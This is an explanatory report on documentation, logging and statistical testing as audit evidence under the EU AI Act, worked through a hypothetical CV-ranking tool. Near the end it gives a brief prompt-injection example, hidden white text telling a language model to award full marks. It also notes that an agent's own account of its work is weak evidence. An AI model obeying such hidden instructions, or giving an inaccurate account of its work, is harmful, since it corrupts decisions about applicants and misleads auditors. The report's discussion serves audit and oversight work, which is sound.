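The software company has so far controlled all its own records, but it would no longer do so if it built version 4 on another firm's general-purpose AI model. The model would read each CV and summarise the applicant's experience before the tool calculated a score. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, adapting the model does not automatically give the company all the duties of a model provider. The company is still the provider of the ranking tool, however, so it has to document the tool and explain a component whose development it never saw.

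Two articles are meant to help. The first, the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the software company and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply fully with the Act. In 2026 the legislators added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide, and made breaches punishable with the same fines as violations of Article 50. MLex had reported on these changes during the negotiations in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

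However, the law cannot give the two companies equal bargaining power. A firm with twenty employees will probably receive the model supplier's standard terms and a link to its documentation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary model terms, from which small firms could at least learn what to ask for.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to prepare two sets of documentation, regardless of the contract's terms. The first is for the AI Office and national authorities, on request, and covers the training and testing process and evaluation results. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations, but the provider may protect its trade secrets.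 The minimum contents of this second set, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies and the release date.

Model providers can use a ready-made template, the Model Documentation Form, which is part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists its eight topics:

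- general information;
- properties of the model;
- distribution and licences;
- use;
- the training process;
- the data used for training, testing and validation;
- computing resources during training;
- energy consumption during training and use.

Each item on the form is labelled as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Companies that sign the Code commit to giving those building on the model the items labelled for them, so these companies see only part of the documentation. The AI Office receives its items only on request, and it may make a request on behalf of a national authority when this is strictly necessary, according to the commitments reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

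With a cooperative supplier, the file for version 4 might look like this.

| Part of Annex IV | What the software company can document | What it probably cannot document |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 2(a) | Which model it chose, why, and how it adapted it | Each step of the supplier's training process |
| Design, 2(b) | Its instructions to the model and how a summary affects the score | Why the model mentions one job in a summary and omits another |
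| Data, 2(d) | Its own records of earlier hires | Which CVs or hiring decisions the model learned from |
| Tests, 2(g) | How the complete tool ranks job applications | The supplier's detailed test logs |
| Changes, 6 | Changes to its own software | Changes to the model that the supplier does not announce |

AESIA recommends recording the exact version of a third-party model, the reasons for choosing it, any changes to it and the steps taken to reduce its risks. It also recommends referencing the supplier's documentation and noting whether the supplier developed the model with high-risk uses in mind. This is sensible, but a reference is only useful if the auditor can open the document. The company should also record what it asked for and did not get, with entries such as "the supplier declined to describe its labelling procedures", because an auditor can't tell from a blank field why the information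 is missing.

The company can still support the claim about women fairly well, because it can run version 4 on the 12,000 test applications and count who reaches the first 30 places without knowing how the supplier trained its model. A claim about development is harder to support. If the company states that its tool "has never learned from biased hiring decisions", it can vouch for its own data but not for the supplier's. The public summary of training content that Article 53 also requires is unlikely to be detailed enough to settle the question.

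The greatest practical danger is again that the system changes while its version number stays the same. If the tool reaches the model over the internet, the supplier may be able to replace the model overnight. The software company would not have changed its own code, and the ranking tool would still be called version 4, but the test report would no longer describe the system in use. The contract should therefore let the software company stay on a fixed version of the model long enough to test the next one, and require the supplier to give notice before any change.

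A model that the company can download and store avoids this problem but raises a legal one. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risks. Article 25 exempts open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption. A developer that releases an open-source model therefore appears to need a written agreement with the software company about necessary information, but has no duty under Article 53 to document that information. In practice, the agreement may be little more than the licence. The company can at least examine the model and keep an unchanged copy for as long as it likes.

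The evidence is weakest when a customer creates the high-risk system. If the supermarket chain replaced its specialised software with an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 would make it the provider of a high-risk system, with the documentation duties of one. The chatbot's original provider must normally help by supplying sufficient documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the chain responsible for a technical file it cannot write. This is fair to a supplier that never wanted its chatbot to select warehouse staff, and it gives the chain a good reason not to use the chatbot that way.

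### Intentions and behaviour

A sceptic could still object that technical documentation mostly records what a company meant to do. Annex IV supports this objection, since the intended purpose, design choices, oversight measures, planned changes and monitoring plan are all intentions or, at best, descriptions of arrangements. The file could make a tool look better or worse than it is, depending on how well and how carefully the company documents it.

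An AI system's behaviour is easier to judge when the company has documented what it intended. If the company has set a minimum threshold of 0.9, a result of 0.84 is a failure by its own standard. Similarly, if the company writes that gaps in employment do not affect the score, an auditor can check this by adding a two-year gap to a CV.

Annex IV also requires some records of what the tool did, including test logs, signed reports and accuracy figures for different groups. Although the company chose the test conditions, these records deserve more weight than the surrounding prose, and an auditor with limited time should probably read them first.

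Companies can also write down their intentions afterwards. A test plan dated 6 September is weak evidence if someone wrote it in November, after the results were known. A date on a PDF does not rule this out, but a document system with a protected history makes it much harder to hide. AESIA recommends version control for the documentation as well as for the AI system. An auditor should ask to see the test plan's history rather than a final copy.

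The objection remains strong for anything that happens after the sale. The software company can document that recruiters should read a random sample of low-ranked applications, that they can overrule the scores, and that the interface includes instructions for doing so. But it wrote all this before the chain hired anyone with the tool, so even a flawless file cannot show whether a recruiter opened the application ranked 212th.

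## Logs as evidence of how a system ran

To find out what happened to the job application ranked 212th, an auditor needs logs, the records that a system writes automatically while it runs. Logs can show which version of the tool scored an applicant, when it did so and what a recruiter did next, but only if the software company decided in advance to record these things and nobody has deleted the logs since.

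### Who must record and keep what

Article 12 of the AI Act concerns the design of the system. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose;
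- monitoring by the provider after the sale;
- monitoring by the deployer during use.

Taken literally, "technically allow" requires only that the tool can keep logs, not that anyone leaves logging on. Other duties partly make up for this, since deployers must monitor the system and follow its instructions, which have to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The software company could also ensure that logging stays on by building the tool so that nobody can switch it off.

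Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers in almost the same words. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators did not change Articles 12 and 19 in 2026.

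Who controls a log depends on how the companies set up the tool. The software company will probably hold the scores if the tool runs on its servers, while the chain will hold them if it runs its own copy. A sensible contract specifies who keeps which logs and for how long, because otherwise each company may assume that the other is keeping them.

The duty to keep logs covers only those that the high-risk system generates, so some of the most important records may fall outside it. If a recruiter exports a hiring tool's ranking of applicants to a spreadsheet and rejects 370 people from there, the tool records at most the export, and the duty does not extend to the spreadsheet. If recruiters have to reject applicants inside the tool, their decisions become part of its log.

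*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a given AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An auditor can check this quickly by picking a date five months ago and asking for that day's log entries.

### What counts as an event

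AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act does not list the data that most systems should record. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, gives providers a method for deciding what to record.

In the draft, CEN/CENELEC define an event broadly, as any change of state or of a particular set of circumstances over time. Their examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. According to a note, an expected change that does not occur can also be an event.

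That note is useful for the ranking tool because software usually records only what people do, and a recruiter who never opens a file does nothing. Under the draft's definition, the company can treat the unopened file as an event and have the tool list every unread application when a vacancy closes.

The draft defines traceability in general as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", from specification to retirement. For Article 12 it has a narrower meaning. The automatic logs must make it possible to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify two things:

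1. The system was operating in conformity with the version that the provider placed on the market.
2. It stayed within the boundaries of its intended purpose.

This definition improves considerably on "appropriate" traceability, because an auditor can now ask what the logs are supposed to prove. It is less helpful to a rejected applicant, because it mentions authorities and providers but not deployers or the people a decision affects, and it concerns how the system functions rather than individual decisions. A log could satisfy both points by showing that version 3.2 ran throughout March and ranked only applicants for shop and warehouse jobs, without containing any applicant's score.

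### How the kind of harm sets the level

Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability its system needs based on the harm the system could do. It starts with the hazardous situations identified in its risk management (circumstances that expose people to a potential source of harm). It then compares the characteristics of each situation with a table of traceability levels, in which certain characteristics add requirements.

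One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. The harm could take much longer than six months to come to light.

In the draft, harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it, and the interference can be economic or psychological. An applicant whose age lowered their score has therefore been harmed even if they never find out. It is harder to say whether the harm is irreversible. The software company could argue that a rejected applicant can apply for the next vacancy, and the applicant could reply that somebody else now has the job and nobody will pay the lost wages. The applicant's argument seems better, but the company decides first and has a reason to choose the answer that requires less of it. An auditor should therefore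 ask the company to explain its reasoning as well as how long it keeps the logs.

The draft's contents list, which the German standards body DIN reproduces, shows that CEN/CENELEC distinguish five classes of events to log. The examples below are for the ranking tool.

| Class of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Events that help people analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system presenting a risk | The share of applicants over 50 in the first 30 places falls sharply |
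| Other events that help people analyse hazardous situations | A CV arrives in a language the company never tested |
| Events that indicate a possible substantial modification | The chain starts using the tool for dismissals |
| Events for monitoring after the sale | The tool and the recruiters begin to disagree more often |
| Events that help the deployer monitor the system | A recruiter overrules a score or leaves a file unopened |

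The provider also has to keep reassessing which events to log. This is reasonable, since nobody at the software company could have known in January that CVs in other languages would be a problem. Because the logged events can change, an auditor may find that the March logs lack a field recorded from June onwards.

### Extra rules for identifying people at a distance

For one kind of system the Act does list the minimum contents of the log. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as facial images with a database. A police camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist is an example. Its logs must contain at least:

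- the date and time when each use started and ended;
- the reference database against which the system checked the data;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item makes another duty auditable. The deployer normally may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate.

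The draft standard has a subclause for each of the four items. It defines operational use as the continuous period when the system is active and identifying people, so a camera that runs all night would count as in use even if no officer is watching the screen. Article 26 also requires each use of a system that searches for people in recorded material to appear in the relevant police file.

The minimum covers only images that led to a match. If officers stop the wrong person, an auditor can find the image that caused the mistake. The auditor cannot use the log to count wanted people the system failed to recognise. Storing an image of every passer-by would solve that problem, but it would also give the police a record of where thousands of innocent people had been. The legislators seem to have struck the right balance, since testers can use volunteers to estimate how often the system misses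 a match.

### The state of the two logging standards

prEN 18229-1 is still a draft, so following it does not give the software company a presumption of conformity. The Serbian standards body's entry for the CEN/CENELEC draft lists 27 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, and the draft's catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If the Commission then needs three months to cite it, providers of recruitment tools will have about three months left before the rules apply, roughly half as long as the overall pace of EN 18286 would suggest.

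The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the engineering. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO and IEC write the technical specification, while the European standard fits it into the legal framework and contains the annex that maps its clauses to the Act. ISO and CEN have cooperated since 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along than the European draft. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it at that stage.

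A provider cannot follow the European standard by reading it alone, because CEN and CENELEC list ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and the draft on risk management as documents whose content forms part of the logging requirements. Of these four documents, counting the European standard itself, only EN 18286 is finished.

The enquiry draft of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), describes log entries that can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and an indication of severity. Logging can begin when something happens in normal operation, such as a user's request, when automated monitoring detects a problem, such as possible bias, or when a person overseeing the system intervenes. The provider must explain and justify in the technical documentation how it decided which events were relevant, how precise its timestamps are and which limits it accepted because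 of privacy or storage. It must also specify what happens when the log memory is full.

The wording of the traceability clause is weaker than an auditor would like, because it says only that entries about events "should be timestamped". In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore it and still comply. However, a later clause requires logs to capture timestamps, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German association of electrical engineers.

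Most of the other required items in VDE's summary concern errors: error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. These are very useful when software breaks. But when a tool unfairly gives someone 41 points, the software has not malfunctioned, and an engineer would see nothing unusual. The software company should therefore log ordinary scores in as much detail as errors.

### Reconstructing a rejection after eight months

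Suppose the 58-year-old applicant applies for a warehouse job in March 2028. The chain has set a threshold of 45 points, and the tool hides applications below it under a heading that recruiters must click to open. The applicant receives a rejection on 10 March and disputes it on 10 November, after hearing that the chain hired several much younger people with less experience. An auditor would need the following log entries to reconstruct what happened.

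| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:14:07, Central European Time | When the tool scored the application |
| Version | 3.2, with a fingerprint of the model file | Which tool produced the score |
| Input reference | Application 20871, with a fingerprint of the document | What information the tool received |
| Score | 41, rank 212 of 400 | What the tool produced |
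| Threshold | 45, set by the chain on 14 January | What the score meant for the applicant |
| Human action | 10 March, 16:42: recruiter R17 rejected 201 applications unopened | Whether a person considered the application |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, so comparing two files' fingerprints shows whether the files are identical.

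With these entries, the auditor can proceed step by step:

1. Find the entry for application 20871 and note the score, version and threshold.
2. Obtain the stored application and compare its fingerprint with the one in the log.
3. Have the company run it through an archived copy of version 3.2. A result of 41 confirms that this is the right document and the right tool.
4. Change the date of birth and graduation year and run it again. A result of 45 or more would show that information about age pushed the applicant below the threshold.
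5. Read the record of the recruiter's action. One click rejected 201 people, so no human judgement corrected the score.

The log alone is not enough for this. The six-month rule covers only log entries, so the company has to decide separately to keep the application and the old version of the tool.

The table below shows how much of the reconstruction survives two common failures.

| Question | Complete records | Logs deleted after six months | Model updated without a version record |
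|---|---|---|---|
| What score did the applicant get? | 41 | Unknown | 41 |
| Which version produced it? | 3.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did information about age affect it? | The auditor can test this | Only for a version that may be the wrong one | The auditor cannot test this |
| Did a recruiter open the file? | No | Unknown | No |

The log entries were deleted in September, two months before the applicant complained. The company can still run the application through version 3.2, but it cannot show that this version was in use or that the threshold was 45 at the time. It may have done nothing wrong, because both companies kept the logs for the minimum six months. To show a breach, an authority would have to argue that six months was not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a hiring tool. That argument is strong if national law still lets the applicant bring a claim in November, because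 disputes about hiring are foreseeable.

Suppose an engineer replaced the model in June with a slightly better one and left the version number at 3.2. The auditor reruns the application in November and gets 52 instead of the logged 41. Because the version record is missing, the auditor has no fingerprint of the March model and cannot tell whether the model changed, someone altered the application, or the logged score is wrong. The company would also fall short of the draft standard's definition of traceability, since nobody could verify that the tool in use was the version the company had placed on the market.

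A version number is only as reliable as the rule for changing it. AAI Institute recommends unique identifiers for datasets and each training run, which would let engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. An automatically calculated fingerprint is safer than a number an engineer types in, because nobody has to remember to update it.

### Privacy and the case for keeping less

Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to delete entries as short as these. A complete log shows who wanted to leave their old job, what score the system gave them and how quickly each recruiter worked. A thief could misuse this information, and so could a manager who wanted to monitor the recruiters. Storage costs would be small because, at 200 bytes each, the entries for 60,000 applications would take up 12 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

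Data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments that this law applies to personal data companies process under the AI Act, so a company cannot use Article 12 alone to justify keeping all its logs indefinitely.

One response is de-identification, which the international draft defines as removing the association between identifying details and the person concerned, so that nobody can identify them even indirectly. This works well for some purposes, such as noticing that scores for older applicants are falling, because the software company needs only ages and scores for that. It doesn't help with the applicant's dispute, because the auditor has to find that applicant's entry.

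Separating the data is more promising. The log contains only a random application number, while the chain keeps the list that links numbers to names in a different system with much stricter access. The company can then set a different period for each part:

- the entry with the version, score and threshold, for as long as it is useful for monitoring;
- the list of names and the stored applications, until the time for bringing a claim has passed;
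- details that neither use requires, such as how long a recruiter looked at each file, not at all.

This does not remove the conflict. The age test needs the whole CV, which is the most sensitive document, and keeping it is harder to justify for the 370 unsuccessful applicants than for a successful one. But the unsuccessful applicants are the most likely to need it. The chain could let applicants choose between early deletion and a longer period that preserves their ability to contest the decision, so that those who choose deletion at least know what they are giving up.

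According to VDE, the international draft requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs. An outside party may receive them only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion when it no longer needs them. An auditor should therefore have a plan ready for protecting the data, because without one the companies will have a legitimate reason to refuse.

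### Logs that the operator could alter

A company that receives a complaint has an incentive to alter its log. In an ordinary database, it can change "rejected unopened" to "opened for two minutes" in a few seconds without leaving a trace. Article 12 does not require companies to prevent this, and the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 concern resilience against "unauthorised third parties" rather than the company itself. The European draft has a subclause on protecting logs, and the international one includes checks for tampering.

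*Immutable Logging*, a guide for software developers, describes two methods. One is storage where a program can write each record once and read it many times, but no user can change or delete the record during a set period. This is simple and strong, although the auditor has to confirm that the company switched it on before the events in question. It also prevents anyone from deleting personal data early, which is another reason to keep names out of the log.

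The other method is a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each entry depends on all the entries before it. If H is the function that calculates fingerprints, the fingerprint of entry *n* is:

fingerprint(*n*) = H(fingerprint(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

Suppose the record of the recruiter's click is entry 5,000. If someone edits it, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will no longer match. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 5,000.

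The weakness of the chain is that the company can recalculate it too. It could edit entry 5,000, generate new fingerprints for everything after it and present a consistent log. To prevent this, the company has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside it. If it sends one to the supermarket every night, it can rewrite at most the current day without detection. However, the supermarket is a poor choice for this dispute because it also benefits if the file appears to have been open. A notary or a commercial timestamping service would have no such interest. The fingerprint contains no readable information about applicants, so sharing it poses very little privacy risk.

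These methods cannot show that an entry was true when the tool wrote it, or that the tool logged every event. If a company never logs unopened files, its log will be intact but incomplete. The auditor can find some omissions by comparing independent records. If the chain's email system sent 400 confirmations to applicants and the log contains 396 scores, four applications are unaccounted for. The applicants' copies of those emails are better evidence than the chain's records, because neither company can edit them.

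### Agents that take thousands of steps

The current ranking tool produces one score per application, so a short log entry describes most of what it did. This would no longer be true if the software company replaced the tool with an agent built on a language model. The chain would give the agent the single task of ranking 400 applicants. For each one, the agent would read the CV, look up unfamiliar qualifications, ask a second model for a summary, compare similar candidates and revise some scores. At 25 steps per applicant, the agent would take 10,000 steps for one vacancy.

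For 60,000 applications a year, that makes 1.5 million steps. If each step takes up 8 kilobytes, because the log includes the text that the agent read and wrote, the total is 12 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as before. A company can easily store that much, but finding the step that mattered is harder, and the additional text is full of personal details.

The international draft partly addresses this by requiring logging functions to allow connections between events to be traced where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. In practice, each entry would include the task number, the application number and a reference to the step that led to it. An auditor could then start from the score of 41 and work backwards through about 25 entries instead of reading 10,000. Comparisons between candidates complicate this, because a mistake in reading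 one person's CV can lower another person's rank.

The draft also lets a company decide which events to log, and how often, according to risk, so it might log more during a cyberattack than in normal operation. This is sensible for a temperature sensor but riskier for an agent because, as the draft's introduction acknowledges, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. For example, looking up a qualification may seem routine, but the agent might fail to recognise an apprenticeship from 1988 and treat the applicant as untrained. It would be safer to record every step at first and later delete only the records of steps that had no influence on any score.

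An agent's own summary of its work is weak evidence, so it also matters who writes the log entries. *Immutable Logging* recommends building logging into the software framework, so that it does not depend on each part of the application writing its own entries. The framework would record the model's input and output text and every outside service the agent used, regardless of what the agent later wrote about them.

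An agent is harder to check than the original tool, even with a complete record, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Running the application again might produce 38 or 46 even if nothing has changed. The log is therefore the only evidence of what happened in March, and the age test needs many runs with each date of birth rather than one.

If another company runs the second model, neither the software company nor the chain controls that company's internal logs, and Articles 19 and 26 do not require either of them to keep those logs. The software company can record what it sent and what it received. To know which version of the model answered, it has to get the supplier to include that information in every reply.

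## How much test results prove

Logs can show what a tool did to one applicant, but a claim about applicants in general, such as the software company's claim about women, has to be tested on many applicants. Even an honest, well-documented test may prove very little. Test results are good audit evidence if they are relevant to the system's intended use, reliable, independent of the audited company, and numerous enough to support the conclusion.

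### Four qualities of good evidence

A test is relevant only if it measures the right thing. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well. Hiring has the same problem. If 400 people applied for one job, a tool that rejected all of them would be right about 399, an accuracy of 99.75%.

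The test cases also have to resemble real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 photos of cats and 100 of dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one with the opposite mix reports 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure would be 90.7%. Both testers could get this figure by weighting their results by the real proportions. An auditor can do the same with a test made up mostly of office jobs if it contains enough warehouse jobs to weight.

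A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives about the same result. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first published a hallucination rate (how often the model presents false information as fact) of 4.2%. OpenAI changed this to 2% within hours and had restored the original figure by the next day. On another benchmark, Astra scored 63% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more powerful one. Both scores can be correct, but readers need to know the set-up to interpret them. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of items in its hallucination test, which readers need to calculate how uncertain the result is.

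Independence matters because whoever runs a test can affect the result by choosing, for example, which cases to use and when to stop. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. A company's own test can still be good evidence if an auditor can repeat it or check the company's choices.

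### How many cases show a low error rate

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Suppose the software company claims that its tool misreads fewer than 1% of CVs, for example by overlooking a job. An auditor picks CVs at random, compares each with what the tool extracted, and finds no errors. How many CVs must the auditor check to support the company's claim?

If the true error rate were 1%, each CV would have a 0.99 chance of being correct, and *n* CVs in a row would all be correct with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

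0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs to see the tool process 299 CVs without an error. The 95% means that a tool with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time, not that the company's claim has a 95% chance of being true.

To allow for one error and keep the same confidence, the auditor would have to plan from the start to test 473 CVs. A small test can also fail a good product. A tool that misreads only 0.5% of CVs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 299 without an error. Showing a lower error rate takes far more CVs, such as 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

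The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If all 299 applicants used the same CV template, the test would mostly show that the tool can read that template. The formula also assumes that nobody hid other attempts. A company whose tool misreads exactly 1% of CVs would have a 64% chance of passing at least once if it ran the test on 20 separate samples. If it showed the auditor only the successful test, the report could be misleading even if every detail in it were accurate.

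### Whether the claim about women holds

The company claims that its tool puts women among the first 30 applicants at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men. An auditor draws 2,000 women and 2,000 men at random from the 60,000 applications the chain receives in a year. The tool put 380 of the women (19%) and 400 of the men (20%) among the first 30, a ratio of 0.95.

This looks like a comfortable pass, but another random sample would have given a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates for women and men, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people in each group, the standard error, which measures how much the logarithm varies between samples, is:

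s = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)] = √(0.81/380 + 0.80/400) ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval is then:

0.95 × e^(±1.96s) ≈ 0.84 to 1.08

The results are therefore compatible with a true ratio of 0.84, which would break the company's promise, and with one of 1.08, which would mean that the tool slightly favours women. The company's claim remains unproven, though the auditor has not shown it to be false.

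To find out how many people the test would need, the auditor assumes that the rates stay the same and asks when the lower end of the interval reaches 0.9:

n = 1.96² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] / [ln(0.95/0.90)]² ≈ 10,900 per group

That makes 21,800 people in total, more than a third of the chain's applications for the year. Even this is a minimum, because if the true ratio is 0.95, about half of all samples of that size will give a lower figure and fall short. For an 80% chance of success, the auditor would need about 22,200 people per group.

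The same formula gives an interval of about 0.86 to 1.02 for the company's own test, in which 5,000 women and 7,000 men produced a ratio of 0.93, so that test does not establish the claim. The company had set a pass mark of 0.9 for the measured ratio, but it should have required the lower end of the interval to reach 0.9.

The interval for that test is only approximate. The company ranked everyone who applied for 60 vacancies, and people who apply for the same job compete for the same 30 places, so their results are not independent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem with several skin images from one patient. They also explain bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many possible test sets from the available data. Here the auditor could repeatedly draw 60 vacancies from the original 60, allowing repeats, and see how much the ratio varies.

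Small groups are the hardest to protect this way. If the auditor found only 200 women and 200 men over 50 who had applied for warehouse jobs, the same rates would give an interval from 0.64 to 1.41. The tool could treat these women very badly and the test would probably not reveal it.

### What the European draft covers

A European standard could specify how providers run and report such calculations. The draft standard on evaluation methods, prEN 18281, will not do so for the ranking tool because it covers only computer vision systems, which interpret or generate images and video.

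CEN-CENELEC's draft of March 2026 defines about 40 metrics and matches them to tasks such as locating objects, following people through a video and generating pictures. The calculation of every quantitative metric must be fully reproducible, and users must correct for imbalance where some categories are much rarer than others. This correction would keep an app that never finds melanoma from scoring well just because melanoma is rare. Representative test data, however, are only recommended. CEN-CENELEC also warn that the metrics describe performance at one point in time, under defined test conditions, and do not on their own guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

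The draft went out for public enquiry on 19 March 2026, and CEN-CENELEC expect to publish the standard in March 2027. The draft refers readers to two international standards for other kinds of AI: ISO/IEC 4213 for tasks such as classification and recommendation, and ISO/IEC 23282 for language. Both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

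### Whether testing should come first

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, objected that the draft AI Act demanded a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wanted every conformity assessment to centre on three elements:

- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it;
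- minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the risks;
- a test of those requirements on independent random cases.

Human oversight and logging are also important in their view, but "come second".

Nobody can predict from the training procedure how a machine learning model will treat new cases. It may handle three or four applications well and fail on a very similar one. Careful development and balanced training data do not remove this uncertainty, so people have to measure how often the model fails. The result applies to future use only if the test cases are a random sample of that use and the developers knew nothing about them.

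Nessler and colleagues' reasoning also counts against relying on methods of explaining AI decisions, though they do not discuss these methods. An explanation of why one applicant scored 41 points does not show how often the tool overlooks relevant experience.

Fixed test sets draw particular criticism because a company that uses the same set repeatedly ends up using information about it in development. If the software company tried three candidate models on its 12,000 test applications and sold the one with the best result, that result probably overstates the model's performance. The company would need fresh applications to support its claim.

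One of the three authors works for TÜV Austria, which sells certificates for AI systems and would benefit from the proposal, but the statistical argument does not depend on that. The final Act still sets no minimum figures, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to leave them to providers as well. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) offers a practical version of the idea in four steps: agree numerical limits with the people concerned, collect a representative sample, estimate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, and calculate an index that shows whether performance is acceptable.

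Critics can reply that random tests miss three kinds of problem. The first is rare harm. If the tool misreads one CV in 1,000, a test of 299 CVs has a 74% chance of missing the fault, though it would affect about 60 of the chain's applicants every year. Those 60 may have something in common, such as a CV layout designed for people with poor eyesight, and an average would not show this.

Conditions also change after a test. Applicants may start writing their CVs with AI, or the company may update the tool. Nessler and colleagues accept that their approach mainly suits systems that stay the same, since only a new test can show whether an update made the system better or worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

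People who want to trick a system choose inputs that a random sample would hardly ever contain. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in white text telling a language model to award full marks. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random tests cannot measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

A provider who has never tested a tool properly cannot make up for it with paperwork. But it is misleading to treat other evidence as secondary to test results, because a test result is only as reliable as the records behind it, and logs from real use offer the best chance of finding the rare faults and changed conditions that the test missed.

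### What each kind of access reveals

Some tests require more than permission to use the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. The examples in the table are about the ranking tool.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Submit applications and change one detail at a time | That a fault exists, and how often it occurs in the sample |
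| Internals ("white-box") | Examine the model's calculations and use them to search for inputs that cause failures | Faults that few people would think to test for, and whether the calculations contain information about age |
| Development records ("outside-the-box") | Read code, data and the results of internal tests | Where a fault came from, and whether the company knew about it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes queries as the minimum for an informative audit, because they produce concrete evidence about the specific system and work for any type of model. The calculations about CVs and about women need only inputs, outputs and a random sample.

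Testing a system with queries can reveal failures, but as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the system without further assumptions. The test with 299 CVs assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample, and even if they do, it only puts an upper limit on the error rate. A developer who knows the auditor's questions in advance can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

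Access to the model's internals would help with the 58-year-old's complaint, though perhaps less than hoped. An auditor could train a small program to guess applicants' ages from the model's intermediate calculations. Guesses no better than chance would be good evidence that age plays no part in the score. But the guesses would probably be quite accurate, because people with long careers tend to be older, and that accuracy would not show that the tool uses age against anyone. Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect.

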